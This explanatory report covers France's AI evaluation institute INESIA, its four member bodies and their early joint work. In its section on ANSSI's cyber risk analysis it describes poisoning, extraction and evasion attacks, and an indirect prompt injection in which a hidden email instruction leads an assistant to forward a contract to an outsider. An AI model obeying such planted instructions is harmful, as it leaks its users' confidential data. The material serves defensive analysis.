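# INESIA's member bodies: ANSSI, Inria, LNE and PEReN in France's AI evaluation institute

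## From calls for a French AI authority to a federation without a legal structure, 2023 to January 2025

The Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) is France's institute for testing AI systems and studying their risks. The government launched it on 31 January 2025, a few days before the AI Action Summit in Paris. INESIA is a federation of four existing public organisations rather than a separate legal entity. Its members are ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the national research institute for digital science and technology; LNE, the national laboratory for metrology (the science of measurement) and testing; and PEReN, a state unit of data scientists who give technical help to regulators. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN), which serves the prime minister and includes ANSSI, steers the work jointly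 with the Direction générale des Entreprises (DGE), the economy ministry's department for business.

### AI safety institutes

INESIA is one of the AI safety institutes that governments began to set up in late 2023. These institutes test advanced AI models and study their risks. Their main tool is the evaluation, a repeatable test of what a model can do, how reliably it does it, or how it fails.

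The idea of a national AI safety institute came from Britain. According to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), the British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023 and renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September. In November, the month Britain hosted the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, the government announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan set one up in February 2024. All three are technical bodies inside government that deal with the safety of advanced AI rather than the rest of AI policy, and none has regulatory powers.

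The first three AI safety institutes took on quite different amounts of laboratory work. In its first months, the British institute tested whether models could help with cyber-attacks, supply expert knowledge of chemistry and biology, or act on their own in ways that people would find hard to control. It also tested whether users could get round the safeguards, and released its testing software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Japan's institute announced that it would do no research and development of its own and planned to draw on other institutes' evaluations.

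The governments at Bletchley declared that nobody fully understood the capabilities of the most advanced models, which made them hard to predict. Until then, AI companies and a few non-profit groups had done most of the testing for dangerous capabilities, and the independent testers could not keep pace with the industry. Araujo and colleagues argue that a state body has two advantages over a non-profit: companies know that the government can legislate if they refuse access to their models, and other agencies may share sensitive information with it. Access is still voluntary, however. In Britain, no law obliges companies to give it, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

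From the start, some critics thought the institutes were too narrow, others thought they were too close to the companies whose products they test, and others feared they would duplicate existing bodies. The worry about duplication was especially relevant in France, where several public organisations already tested software or measured the performance of AI systems.

### The Institut Montaigne's proposal

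The Institut Montaigne, a Paris think tank, made recommendations on AI evaluation in April 2023 in *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance*. Its full plan followed in January 2024 in *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, by Milo Rignell. Rignell considered France late. Britain, the United States and Singapore had all announced institutes, and Paris was to host a world summit on AI, then expected at the end of 2024. France had also signed an agreement at Bletchley that let governments test the leading companies' models before release, but it had no body responsible for using that access.

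Rignell thought France had the skills. LNE had about fifteen people evaluating AI systems, ANSSI had a centre that certified the security of digital products, and the data protection authority was guiding three AI projects through a supervised trial scheme. But he complained that these efforts were uncoordinated, that none covered large general-purpose models (the kind behind chatbots such as ChatGPT), and that they lacked the people and money to do so.

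He proposed two steps. The first was an AI evaluation centre, which the government could open in the first half of 2024 without waiting for legislation. It would have:

- tested the most advanced models with the help of researchers from Inria and other public institutes, and informed the security and intelligence services of what it found;
- coordinated the French position in the committees that write European and international standards, because companies would in practice comply with the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on artificial intelligence, by following those standards;
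- helped French AI companies to comply with the Act and taken on some of the cost.

Rignell estimated that helping companies would require at least ten full-time staff, and evaluation forty to fifty. He suggested LNE as the host, with a network of researchers from Inria and elsewhere. LNE was the nearest French equivalent of the American standards agency that housed the US institute, and it was used to working with companies, ministries and universities.

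The second step, which needed an act of Parliament, would turn the centre into an independent administrative authority. It would keep its staff, funding and tasks, and would also become a regulator, supervising general-purpose AI systems directly and helping sector regulators supervise other AI systems.

Rignell's argument centred on independence. Governments want their countries to lead in AI, he reasoned, and if it became hard to build better systems quickly without taking greater risks, they would be tempted to play the risks down and cut spending on evaluation. He did not want to copy agencies like ANSSI, which answers directly to the government. He preferred the example of nuclear safety, where an independent authority with 516 staff and a budget of €68 million supervised the industry and reported to Parliament every year, while a separate expert institute with €288 million did research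 and gave technical support. (The two merged in January 2025.) Rignell admitted that the comparison was limited, since AI had no dedicated infrastructure in France and little direct industrial footprint.

Unlike INESIA, which is a federation, Rignell's authority would have had a basis in statute, so only Parliament could have abolished it. Its members would have taken no instructions from ministers, and it would have had its own staff and budget and legal power over companies. It would not have had its own legal personality, because under the general law on independent authorities that Parliament passed in 2017, an independent administrative authority has none and acts in the name of the State.

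### The LNE and Inria agreement of May 2024

The first official step closely resembled the first half of Rignell's plan. LNE's *AI* (2024), dated 23 May 2024, announced a framework agreement under which LNE and Inria would set up a programme called "AI Evaluation" and run it through an AI evaluation centre. Thomas Grenon signed for LNE and Bruno Sportisse for Inria, in the presence of Marina Ferrari, the secretary of state for digital affairs.

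The partners set three objectives. First, they would research security risks, as well as methods, protocols and metrics for evaluating general-purpose models. Second, they would develop new tests and offer test facilities to companies and public administrations, with priority for systems that fall under the AI Act. Third, they would hold a recurring international evaluation campaign to certify how well general-purpose models perform on set tasks. LNE did not give a budget, staff numbers or an opening date.

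Rignell had put the same two bodies, LNE and Inria, at the centre of his scheme four months earlier. His acknowledgements list Fabien Le Voyer, then deputy director of Inria's AI programme, and a DGE official among the people he had consulted. They don't show whether the idea came from the think tank or the officials.

Observers soon treated the planned centre as France's AI safety institute. In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues listed an "AI Evaluation Center" for France among the institutes of seven jurisdictions and marked its funding as unclear. They thought that France, which had recast the safety summit as an "action" summit and put more weight on innovation, might start a second wave of institutes with broader aims. A review of the national AI strategy, ActuIA's *After ChatGPT SNIA review as of December 7 2024*, described France as the only EU member state in the international network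 of such institutes "and thus to have an AI Safety Institute". France did not launch INESIA until eight weeks later.

In October 2026, LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) reported that Inria was launching a €13.5 million programme on the safety and reliability of AI systems, with the same name as the programme in the 2024 agreement. If it is the same programme, it launched more than two years after the agreement was signed.

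### The launch on 31 January 2025

Clara Chappaz, the minister delegate for artificial intelligence and digital affairs, inaugurated INESIA on 31 January 2025. InDiplomacy reported her saying that the institute would "help us to understand intelligence models to build trust". LNE (2025) lists the three missions that the government gave INESIA: evaluating the reliability and performance of AI models, securing advanced models, and supporting regulation. The SGDSN and the DGE would lead the institute with support from France 2030, the State's investment plan, though LNE does not say how much.

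The mission of securing advanced models is closest to the work of the British and American institutes. De Giovanni (2025), in *The AI Race*, a lawyer's summary of the new measures, describes it as the analysis of systemic risks to national security. The other two missions are broader. In Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* (2025), Le Voyer, by then director of Inria's AI programme, explained that other institutes concentrate on the security problems of advanced AI, while INESIA works within the AI Act and so covers any type of system the Act regulates, generative or not. Le Voyer expected INESIA to supply metrics and test protocols for Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, on matters such as robustness, cybersecurity and transparency. It would also compare systems and build benchmarks where none existed, for example in French. A medical imaging tool or a program that sorts job applications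 could therefore come within INESIA's scope, though neither has much to do with the frontier risks discussed at Bletchley.

The government presented the institute as "a first in Europe" in *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle, 2025). That is true only of national institutes within the European Union, since Britain's was fourteen months older.

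### What "without creating a new legal structure" means

The description of INESIA as a federation without a legal structure comes from the official announcement, which is available in English in Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs*. Le Voyer says more bluntly that INESIA has no legal personality and that "no new entity is created". The announcement is the closest thing INESIA has to a founding text. Campus France, LNE and Inria mention no decree or statute behind the launch, and existing public bodies do not need one to cooperate.

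INESIA has no legal personality, meaning it cannot hold rights and duties in its own name, so it cannot employ anybody. A researcher who works on a joint test has a contract with Inria, LNE or the State, and answers to that employer's managers. Araujo and colleagues note that the British and American institutes recruited well-known specialists from outside government, including Geoffrey Irving in London and Paul Christiano in Washington. A similar French candidate would have to join one of INESIA's member bodies, on that body's terms.

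INESIA also cannot sign a contract. Suppose an AI company offers France early access to a model but wants a confidentiality agreement first. Inria and LNE are legal persons and can sign for themselves, while ANSSI and PEReN are services of the State, which signs for them. An agreement with one member does not bind or protect the others unless they are parties to it. According to Inria's interview with Le Voyer, Inria had already had bilateral agreements with each of the other three for several years, and agreements like these can cover the joint work.

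INESIA cannot receive a grant or own a computing cluster, so any France 2030 funds must go to a member or to another body that can hold them, and each recipient accounts for its own share. A company that believed a faulty test report had damaged its business could not sue INESIA. It would have to find out who had done the work and then sue Inria, LNE or the State. If several members had worked on the test together, they would need to have agreed in advance who would bear the cost.

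The form also makes the institute easy to change. A fifth organisation could join, or ministers could let the arrangement lapse, without a vote in Parliament.

### Reasons for the form, and the case against it

Official statements give more detail on why France wanted an institute than on why it chose a federation without a legal structure. The economy ministry, as quoted by Campus France, wrote that France needed tools to guarantee the security of AI in sensitive sectors such as medicine and education, and that support for innovation must "go hand in hand with anticipation of the possible risks". It presented the launch as in line with the Seoul Declaration of May 2024, in which France and other governments committed to cooperate on AI safety, and wanted France to "play a full role" in the international network. The stated reason for choosing a federation is that the expertise already existed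 and needed bringing together. Le Voyer spoke of a common strategy for bodies that had been working together on the subject for over a year.

Rignell had made part of this argument too, writing that France did not need another public body and should gather scattered expertise in an existing one. Lack of time was probably another reason, though no official said so. A statute would have had to pass through Parliament, and the summit was days away.

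There is also a good argument against giving such an institute a regulator's powers. Araujo and colleagues think the first institutes benefited from having no such powers, because this kept them small, quick and out of political disputes. The AI Act had also since removed much of the job Rignell had in mind. Its final version gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on providers of general-purpose models, so a French authority could not have supervised those providers under the Act.

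De Giovanni, Campus France and InDiplomacy report no objections to INESIA's form at the time of the launch. The Institut Montaigne had published the case against it a year earlier, and the part about independence still applies. Both steering departments belong to the executive. The DGE normally helps French companies grow, including AI developers, and it now also has a say in how the State tests AI models. ANSSI, which Rignell gave as an example of an agency too close to government, is one of the four members. A critic could add that INESIA had four hosts and two supervising departments, while Rignell's evaluation centre, a modest first step that needed no legislation, was to have one host and at least fifty people assigned to it. LNE and Inria gave no staff number for INESIA when they described its launch.

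## The four member bodies and the work each one does

At the launch, the government gave the three missions to INESIA as a whole and did not say which member would do what. Only Inria has described a task of its own, leading the research programme. The roles below for ANSSI, LNE and PEReN are inferences from each body's usual mandate and earlier work on AI.

### ANSSI

The government created ANSSI in 2009 under the SGDSN, according to a committee chair at an Assemblée nationale hearing with the agency's director general, Vincent Strubel. Legally, it is a "service with national competence", a central government unit that covers the whole country and has no legal personality. It answers to the prime minister through the SGDSN, not to a ministry.

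ANSSI's *Artificial intelligence (AI)* divides the agency's AI work into three parts: protecting AI systems from attack, using AI to defend other systems, and preparing for attackers who use AI. The agency's main guidance from before INESIA is a set of security recommendations for generative AI systems, whose English version is dated 27 September 2024. It has since published guidance with foreign partners, including design principles in August 2025 for language-model systems in which no component trusts another by default.

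ANSSI's *Cybersécurité des systèmes d’intelligence artificielle* defines the cybersecurity of an AI system, much as it would for any computer system, as the study of the system's vulnerabilities and ways to fix them. The aim is to protect the system's confidentiality (attackers can't read what they shouldn't), integrity (they can't alter it) and availability (they can't put it out of action). A vulnerability may lie in one component, in the architecture, or in the system's connection to a wider network.

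An AI system differs from other software because at least one component contains a model that has learned from data. ANSSI therefore treats training as part of the supply chain, since anyone who corrupts the training data also corrupts the model and the system that uses it. The analysis also depends on whether the attacker can only send queries through an interface or has greater means, such as having the hardware, knowing the model's architecture or being able to write to part of the training data.

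ANSSI classes wrong answers, "hallucinations" and poor performance as safety problems rather than cybersecurity problems, because they need no attacker. It makes an exception for errors that weaken security indirectly, and gives the example of a system that turns plain-language requests into firewall rules. If the rules are too lax, an intruder can exploit them. A coding assistant that produces vulnerable code creates a similar risk. This definition of cybersecurity puts most of INESIA's first mission, reliability and performance, outside ANSSI's field.

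ANSSI also certifies the security of digital products. A manufacturer applies, a laboratory licensed by ANSSI examines and attacks the product, and ANSSI decides whether to grant a certificate based on the laboratory's report. AI is harder to certify because a certificate applies to the version the laboratory examined, and suppliers replace their models often. Examiners also can't find a model's weaknesses by reading its code, since the model's behaviour comes from training.

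ANSSI was still working on its evaluation method in the summer of 2026. According to La Lettre's *L'Anssi cherche un prestataire pour expertiser sa méthode* (2026), it faced heavy demand to assess products and systems that contain AI. It issued a call for tenders, linked to a working group called Sepia, for a second expert opinion on its approach to future evaluations. The search for a contractor is a little surprising, since two of ANSSI's partners in INESIA specialise in evaluation methods. But an outsider may be more independent, and problems with the method are easier to correct before the evaluations begin.

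A sound method is especially important because ANSSI's decisions can bind buyers. Besides certifying products, the agency can "qualify" them, which amounts to a recommendation by the State. Operators of vital infrastructure must use certain ANSSI-qualified security products. La Lettre reported in the same week that French manufacturers were campaigning to keep that obligation. They saw a bill on resilience as their last chance to block a rule change that would reopen the market to American products. No other INESIA member has such authority over cybersecurity products.

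ANSSI also advises on encryption. It issued an opinion on advances made with AI and their impact on cryptography after several publications reported progress on mathematical problems.

### Inria

The French state founded Inria in 1967, under the name IRIA, to do research in computing. Inria is a public scientific and technological establishment, and the ministries for research and industry supervise it jointly.

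In 2018 the State asked Inria to coordinate the research part of the national AI strategy. Inria also leads a national AI research programme with two other public research organisations, the CEA and the CNRS. The programme has a budget of €73 million over six years, according to CEA's *Lancement du PEPR Intelligence artificielle* (2024). It covers subjects such as the mathematical foundations of AI, models that need less data and computing power, and trustworthy AI.

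Inria's role in INESIA is the clearest of the four. Le Voyer said in an interview with Inria that it would lead the institute's research programme and involve the whole national scientific community. In the same interview, his colleague Karteek Alahari said evaluation needs organised research because teams around the world study it without any common organisation and new models come out every month. Tests can also become unreliable once their questions are public. A developer may train a model on them, on purpose or by accident, and a high score may then show only that the model has memorised the answers.

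The research programme depends on a second role the State has given Inria, managing the national programme agency for digital research. The agency plans national programmes and brings together the organisations that carry them out (Inria, 2025). According to Inria's annual report for 2024, the agency effectively launched that year, as Inria took on more national responsibilities. The money comes from France 2030, so Inria can organise work well beyond what its own teams and budget would allow.

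The agency has three kinds of programme that show what it can support:

- The AI evaluation programme of 2026, which LaLIST describes as part of the agency's mission, is the one closest to INESIA's work.
- The French government put €25 million into a programme, also under Inria's direction, to measure and reduce the environmental footprint of digital technology.
- In "Pionniers de l'IA", a competition for AI projects in industry, health and other sectors, the agency works with the public investment bank Bpifrance. The French government selects projects in phases, with a review of their technical and economic merit after each.

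None of the other three members has a comparable role in directing research money. Combining this role with evaluation work could create a conflict of interest for Inria. Alahari calls Inria a neutral actor, but "Pionniers de l'IA" is meant to make France a leader in advanced AI. If INESIA later tested a project from that competition, Inria would have helped both to choose the project and to develop the methods for judging it. Separate teams and published test results would reduce the problem.

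### LNE

LNE began in 1901 as the testing laboratory of the Conservatoire national des arts et métiers, a public college in Paris. A 1978 law made it a public industrial and commercial establishment under the ministry for industry. Unlike the State's own services, it earns part of its income by selling tests and certificates to companies.

By February 2025, LNE had specialised in the metrology of AI for more than 15 years and had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations, covering language processing, image processing and robotics. That is roughly 100 a year, though the total doesn't show how large or difficult the tests were. Most took place before chatbots made AI testing a political subject. Within INESIA, LNE probably handles the first mission, reliability and performance, which is its usual work.

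LNE contributes the discipline of measurement. When a company reports that its system is "97% accurate", a metrologist also wants to know which cases it was tested on, what counted as an error, how large the margin of uncertainty is, and whether another laboratory would get the same figure. In an invented example, based on general statistical practice rather than a particular LNE protocol, a transport company wants to use a program that reads job applications and marks the applicants who hold a lorry licence.

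1. The laboratory first defines the task. For each application, the program must answer "licence" or "no licence". The laboratory fixes the version of the program and its settings, because a later update could behave differently.
2. It then assembles the test data: 1,000 applications that resemble the ones the company receives and that the developer has never seen. Two people read each application independently and record the right answer, and a third settles their disagreements.
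3. The metric is the failure rate, the number of wrong answers divided by the number of applications. The program gets 30 wrong, so the rate is 30/1,000, or 3%.
4. To work out the uncertainty, the laboratory treats the applications as a random sample. The standard error is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 1,000), or about 0.54 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 1.1 points, and so a 95% interval of about 2% to 4%. If the laboratory repeated the test many times with new samples, about 95% of the intervals it calculated in this way would contain the true rate.
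5. The report states the rate and the interval, along with the program's version, the origin of the applications, the definition of a failure and the conditions of the test, so that another laboratory could repeat it.

If the company will accept at most 5% failures, the program passes. If its limit is 3.5%, the test is inconclusive, because the interval includes rates above and below that limit. Halving the interval's width would take four times as many applications.

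An average can also hide a high failure rate in one group. Suppose 100 of the applications were scanned paper forms, and 12 of the 30 failures were among them. The failure rate for scans is 12%, with an interval of about 6% to 18%, compared with 2% for the other 900 applications. A good report would give both rates, because the program would be more likely to misjudge people who apply on paper.

The calculation covers only chance variation in the sample, not mistakes in the recorded answers or a change in the kind of people who apply next year. It would also understate the uncertainty if the laboratory had used 100 applications ten times each, since repeated trials on the same document are not independent. The metric is harder to define for a chatbot, because two different answers may both be acceptable and people may disagree about which is better.

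### PEReN

PEReN is the youngest member. The French government created it by a decree of 31 August 2020 as a service with national competence, the same legal form as ANSSI. The ministers for the economy, communication and digital affairs share authority over it. According to the Ministère de la Culture, the head of the DGE handles its administration and finances.

PEReN originally worked on online platforms rather than AI as such. A regulator that suspects a marketplace or a social network of breaking the rules may have lawyers and economists but nobody who can examine a ranking algorithm. PEReN's data scientists provide that skill by producing tools, studies and advice for ministries and independent regulators. They remain PEReN employees, and the regulator decides what to do with the results. PEReN's *Rapport d'activité 2021* leaves out certain projects, or describes them only vaguely,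 because they are confidential.

One of PEReN's tools is the automated collection of data from online services. The French government (2025) issued a decree on 27 August 2025 that specifies how PEReN may do this in its experiments. For example, a regulator might suspect that a travel site charges owners of expensive phones more. A program could send the site the same search at the same moment from many simulated phones that differ only in model, and record the prices. If the prices differed consistently, the regulator would have a reason to demand an explanation. This method requires neither the site's code nor its cooperation. However, many sites forbid automated collection in their terms of use, so PEReN needs a clear legal basis.

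PEReN has begun to apply these skills to newer systems. Its job notice for a senior data scientist, *CHEF(FE) DE PROJET*, lists duties that include studying the performance of recent algorithms, especially in generative AI, and designing experiments to collect data from websites and mobile phones. The recruit must also know the law on data processing.

PEReN fits most naturally into INESIA's third mission, support for regulation. LNE and Inria could also examine algorithms, but PEReN is a shared team inside the State whose main job is to examine them for regulators.

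### Overlaps and a gap

ANSSI and LNE both have reason to test how AI systems handle inputs their designers did not expect. For example, if mud on a road sign makes a car misread it, the error is a safety problem under ANSSI's definition and falls to LNE. If somebody puts a sticker on the sign to fool the car, the same error is the result of an attack and falls to ANSSI. The two bodies might use nearly the same images and metric, so it would make sense for them to share the test data and for ANSSI to add its knowledge of how attackers behave.

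Inria and LNE both work on evaluation methods, which is why they had already signed their agreement in 2024. Both invent methods and turn them into routine tests, although a reasonable division would leave the inventing to Inria and the routine tests to LNE.

Inria and PEReN both work on online platforms. Since 2020 an Inria project called RegalIA has built software to detect how companies such as Amazon, Booking.com and Airbnb set prices and rank offers. The project works with PEReN, and Inria reports that public bodies including the Court of Auditors have asked for RegalIA's help. A regulator with a question about an algorithm could reasonably go to either Inria or PEReN.

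None of the four bodies normally studies whether an advanced model could help somebody make a biological or chemical weapon. ANSSI's expertise is limited to cyber risks. The British institute began testing models' knowledge of biology and chemistry in its first months. To do similar tests, INESIA would need specialists from elsewhere in the State, perhaps through the SGDSN, which coordinates French planning against biological and chemical threats.

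### What supervision under the AI Act requires

The AI Act will give the members' technical work legal consequences. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those with uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, education, credit and policing. The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay that would depend on whether technical standards were ready. The final compromise, which followed a political agreement on 7 May 2026, instead sets a fixed date, which is 2 December 2027 according to ACPR (2026), the French supervisor of banks and insurers.

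The Commission had also proposed to postpone the rules for AI in regulated products, such as industrial machines, to August 2028. CeSIA, a Paris non-profit that works on AI safety, objected in *À qui profite la simplification des règles ?* that the lack of standards was a poor excuse for delay, because Article 41 of the Act lets the Commission set temporary specifications. The delay for Annex III systems gives INESIA's members sixteen more months to prepare tests, but people affected by those systems must wait longer for protection.

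France plans to divide supervision among many authorities. A September 2025 draft scheme by the DGCCRF (the economy ministry's consumer protection department) and the DGE would give most Annex III uses, including recruitment and biometrics, to the CNIL, the data protection authority (DGCCRF and DGE, 2025). The ACPR would cover financial services, and the highest courts would supervise AI that judges use. ANSSI and PEReN would provide a shared pool of technical skills for all of them. *EU AI Act Implementation* found that France had still not formally designated its authorities, and notes that many would have only one to three uses of AI to supervise. That would hardly justify a separate laboratory for each.

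The pool would give ANSSI and PEReN defined roles under the AI Act scheme, not under INESIA. LNE's contribution to supervision is still an inference from its skills and INESIA's mission to support regulation.

The Act requires the supplier of a high-risk system, such as the invented recruitment program, to declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Suppose the supplier declares a failure rate of 2.5% and the CNIL wants to check it. PEReN's data scientists could obtain the program and its records through the CNIL's legal powers, run it and check whether it treats some groups of applicants differently. They would need a suitable set of applications, an agreed definition of failure and a calculation of uncertainty, which are LNE's speciality. A result of 3%, with an interval of 2% to 4%, would be consistent with the declared 2.5% but would be good evidence against a declared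 rate of 1%. ANSSI would examine whether an attacker could manipulate the program or extract applicants' data.

LNE would have to avoid conflicts of interest with its customers. Under its 2024 agreement with Inria, it planned to offer test facilities to companies. If LNE tested the recruitment program for the supplier and then helped the CNIL check the declared figure, it would be reviewing its own work. The CNIL would then need a different laboratory, or at least a separate team with its own test data.

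The DGE has a similar difficulty because some companies it supports will sell the systems that PEReN examines. It manages PEReN's budget, and under the draft plan it would also represent France on the European AI Board, where member states coordinate how they apply the Act.

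## Working together: joint analyses, international tests and first publications, February 2025 to December 2026

All four members of INESIA co-signed a publication a week after the institute's launch. On 7 February 2025, three days before the AI Action Summit, ANSSI presented this analysis of the cyber risks to AI systems at a scientific event organised by the Institut Polytechnique de Paris. Inria, LNE and PEReN contributed, as did two bodies outside INESIA, the CNIL and AMIAD (the defence ministry's AI agency). *Développer la confiance dans l'IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025) lists each body separately in its credits, which do not mention INESIA.

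Most of the work must have taken place before INESIA existed. According to its press release, ANSSI consulted several public and private organisations with experience of AI, and nineteen foreign bodies co-signed the English version, which almost certainly took more than a week. The co-signatories came from eighteen countries (two were Dutch), and most were cybersecurity or intelligence agencies. Britain's signatory was its National Cyber Security Centre rather than its AI Safety Institute, and no American body signed.

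### The cyber risk analysis

The analysis covers attacks on AI systems and only briefly mentions how attackers and defenders use AI, although ANSSI notes that AI has already reduced the skill needed for phishing, finding vulnerabilities and writing malicious code. In February 2025, the agency still considered cheap, large-scale attacks that use AI at every stage a future possibility.

ANSSI begins with the supply chain, which depends on computing power, models and their supporting software, and data. A different company may provide each of these, and some companies take security much more seriously than others. An organisation that buys an AI system therefore also takes on the weaknesses of suppliers it may never have heard of.

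The analysis sorts attacks into three families:

- *Poisoning* alters the training data or the model, and changes the system's response to all inputs or to a particular one.
- *Extraction* recovers confidential information from a trained system, such as the model's parameters or its training data.
- *Evasion* alters the input so that the system does not work as expected.

Suppose a hospital uses a program to look for tumours in scans. An attacker could poison the program by adding mislabelled scans to its training data, or extract a patient's scan from the finished model. In an evasion attack, they might change a few pixels of one scan so that the program misses the tumour. ANSSI thinks poisoning takes some effort, because developers already use practices that make their models more resistant to bad data, but considers it especially dangerous in uses such as medical imaging.

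Some of the most serious risks are not specific to AI. ANSSI describes a break-in to the infrastructure hosting an AI system as "particularly plausible" and critical. Attackers could break in through ordinary technical flaws or human mistakes. They could also tamper with an open-source software library that many AI developers use.

Connecting an AI system to other systems creates another risk, because an attacker who controls it may be able to reach those systems too. ANSSI gives the example of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model will read. If a company's assistant can read incoming email and search internal files, an attacker could send an email with a hidden instruction to find a contract and forward it to an outside address. When an employee asks for a summary of the day's messages, the assistant reads the instruction and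 may follow it, in which case the attacker gets the contract without stealing a password. The danger is greater when the assistant is connected to industrial equipment, since it can then affect the physical world.

ANSSI also warns of risks from the people who use these systems. Untrained staff may rely too much on automation and fail to notice when a system behaves abnormally. Some use consumer chatbots without their IT department's approval and may leak confidential data. Over time, an organisation could become so dependent on AI that its staff could no longer take over when the AI failed.

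Most of the recommendations follow from these risks. Organisations should map their suppliers and datasets, limit connections to those the task requires, and monitor the system throughout its use. They should decide how much autonomy to give the system based on how critical its actions are, and have a person approve those actions where necessary. A checklist adds questions such as whether a supplier is financially sound and whether the customer could get its data back from a cloud provider in reasonable time.

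ANSSI recommends that policymakers support research on attacks against machine learning, as well as security evaluations and certification based on common standards. It also wants cybersecurity agencies and AI safety institutes to agree on who is responsible for what. France had partly addressed this by making ANSSI a member of INESIA, whereas in Britain the cybersecurity agency and the AI safety institute are separate.

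The analysis is a useful guide to what can go wrong, but it isn't the kind of evaluation AI safety institutes carry out. ANSSI calls it a high-level overview rather than a full list of vulnerabilities. It describes routes of attack and precautions but doesn't score particular models, so a buyer could not use it to choose between two products.

### The crisis exercise

On 11 February, the second day of the summit, ANSSI held a crisis exercise based on the analysis. The agency had concluded that AI and cybersecurity specialists did not cooperate enough, and wanted them to work through an emergency together. It published the lessons in September as *AI & Cyber* (2025).

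More than 200 professionals of 20 nationalities took part, with 50 facilitators and observers. They included people from 70 companies, including large technology firms and start-ups. ANSSI organised the event with Campus Cyber, a cybersecurity hub near Paris, and several of the hub's member organisations. ANSSI presented the exercise as its own rather than INESIA's, and credited Inria, LNE and PEReN for their part in the earlier analysis.

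The participants discussed two scenarios in which an attacker compromised the AI supply chain, with eleven questions to guide them. They agreed that ordinary security practices still applied and that organisations could use their existing crisis plans. But several features of AI made an incident harder to handle:

- Data sellers and model providers lengthen a supply chain that organisations already struggle to control.
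- Information about vulnerabilities in AI models is scarce, and organisations rarely share it.
- Investigators may be unable to work out why a system behaved as it did unless its designers made it record its decisions and any changes to the model.
- When something fails, supplier and customer may disagree about who was responsible for the model, the data or the decision.

The participants proposed attacking models to find their weaknesses, for example with prompt injections, and testing a limited version of a system before releasing it widely. They also wanted developers to keep training environments strictly separate from the systems that customers use. They thought public security alerts should be written so that data scientists can act on them, because data scientists would often have to repair the model.

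Two of the summary's recommendations are harder to follow. Differential privacy adds random noise during training so that a model reveals little about any one record, but it usually makes the model less accurate. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on data without decrypting it, but it is still slow for large models.

ANSSI reports that suppliers should protect their customers, but that customers must make their own checks, especially with open-source models, whose code they can examine. Reading the code can reveal a faulty library but not most of the weaknesses a model acquired in training, and few customers could test for those themselves. This is a good reason to have a public body that runs such tests and publishes the results. The participants' call for evaluations and certification based on common standards, like those the AI Act provides for, also supports this.

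The lessons summarise discussions, and ANSSI states that they do not bind the participants or the organisers. The agency counts 57 press articles about the exercise, which is a measure of publicity. One exercise could not show whether the companies would now respond better to a real attack. ANSSI released its scenario and materials in English so that any organisation can repeat the exercise with its own staff.

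### Joint tests with other countries

France also tests AI models with other governments through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. France took part in the network's second and third joint tests, both in 2025, with Australia, Canada, the European Union, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

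Singapore's institute led the second test, which examined whether a model's safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and gave them to two models whose weights anyone can download. The ten languages included French, Japanese, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. Both a language model and human reviewers assessed the answers.

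The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, as did the reliability of the automatic grader when compared with the human reviewers. If a model appears less safe in French than in English, the cause may therefore be the model, a clumsy translation or grading errors in French. The participants concluded that such tests need translations adapted to each culture, clearer instructions for human reviewers and more thorough checks of the automatic grader.

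The third test covered agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or an email account. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. The participants tested open and closed models on tasks from public benchmarks. They were mainly interested in how to run the tests, so the results are weak evidence about which models are safe.

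In February 2026 the network set out which evaluation practices its members agreed on and which questions were still open, including how to measure whole systems rather than models. The email assistant shows why this is difficult. The model inside it might refuse a harmful request in a laboratory test and still forward the contract once it has access to an inbox. Another company could use the same model safely by not letting it send messages. Testers would have to decide which tools and permissions to include, and their result would apply only to that combination. ANSSI had already examined whole systems in the 2025 analysis, which described their risks, an easier task than measuring them.

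### Inria's programme and the publications of December 2026

Inria announced its €13.5 million evaluation programme on 22 September 2026. The title of LaLIST's notice describes it as a scientific roadmap for "the evaluation and security of artificial intelligence", almost the same words as INESIA's full name, but the notice does not mention INESIA or give the programme's partners or duration.

The subject fits the research role Inria had described for itself within INESIA, so the programme may in practice be INESIA's research effort, even though only Inria is named as running it. If it belongs to Inria alone, it would not have to include ANSSI or PEReN, though LNE would have a strong claim to take part because of its 2024 agreement with Inria.

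INESIA itself issued its first publications on 7 December 2026, more than 22 months after its launch, according to Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026). The article refers to a "national monitoring institute", evidently INESIA, and includes a photograph of Nicolas Roche, the head of the SGDSN. It describes France as far behind the United States and China in creating AI models and trying to gain influence through its expertise in safety instead.

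That strategy requires access to leading models, but France doesn't have to build them. Open models are easy to obtain. For closed ones, INESIA's members can test the version on sale to the public, or ask the developer for deeper access or an early copy. Most of those developers are foreign, and a record of careful published tests would give them more reason to agree.

### How the members coordinate

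ANSSI led the joint work of February 2025, and the other bodies contributed. It was the obvious leader because the subject was cybersecurity. It also brought in the CNIL and AMIAD, so it chose its partners according to the subject rather than their membership of INESIA. Having one body lead is simple and needs no common staff, but it works less well for a subject that two members could lead, such as evaluation methods, or one that none of them normally covers.

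The SGDSN and the DGE are supposed to settle such questions, since they steer the institute. LNE describes INESIA's purpose as ensuring national security in AI and building public trust, which roughly matches the interests of the two departments. They could still disagree, for example if a test found a serious weakness in a French company's model. The SGDSN might want to keep the details secret, while the DGE might worry about the company's sales. ANSSI is also part of the SGDSN, which gives the SGDSN a closer connection to ANSSI than to the other members.

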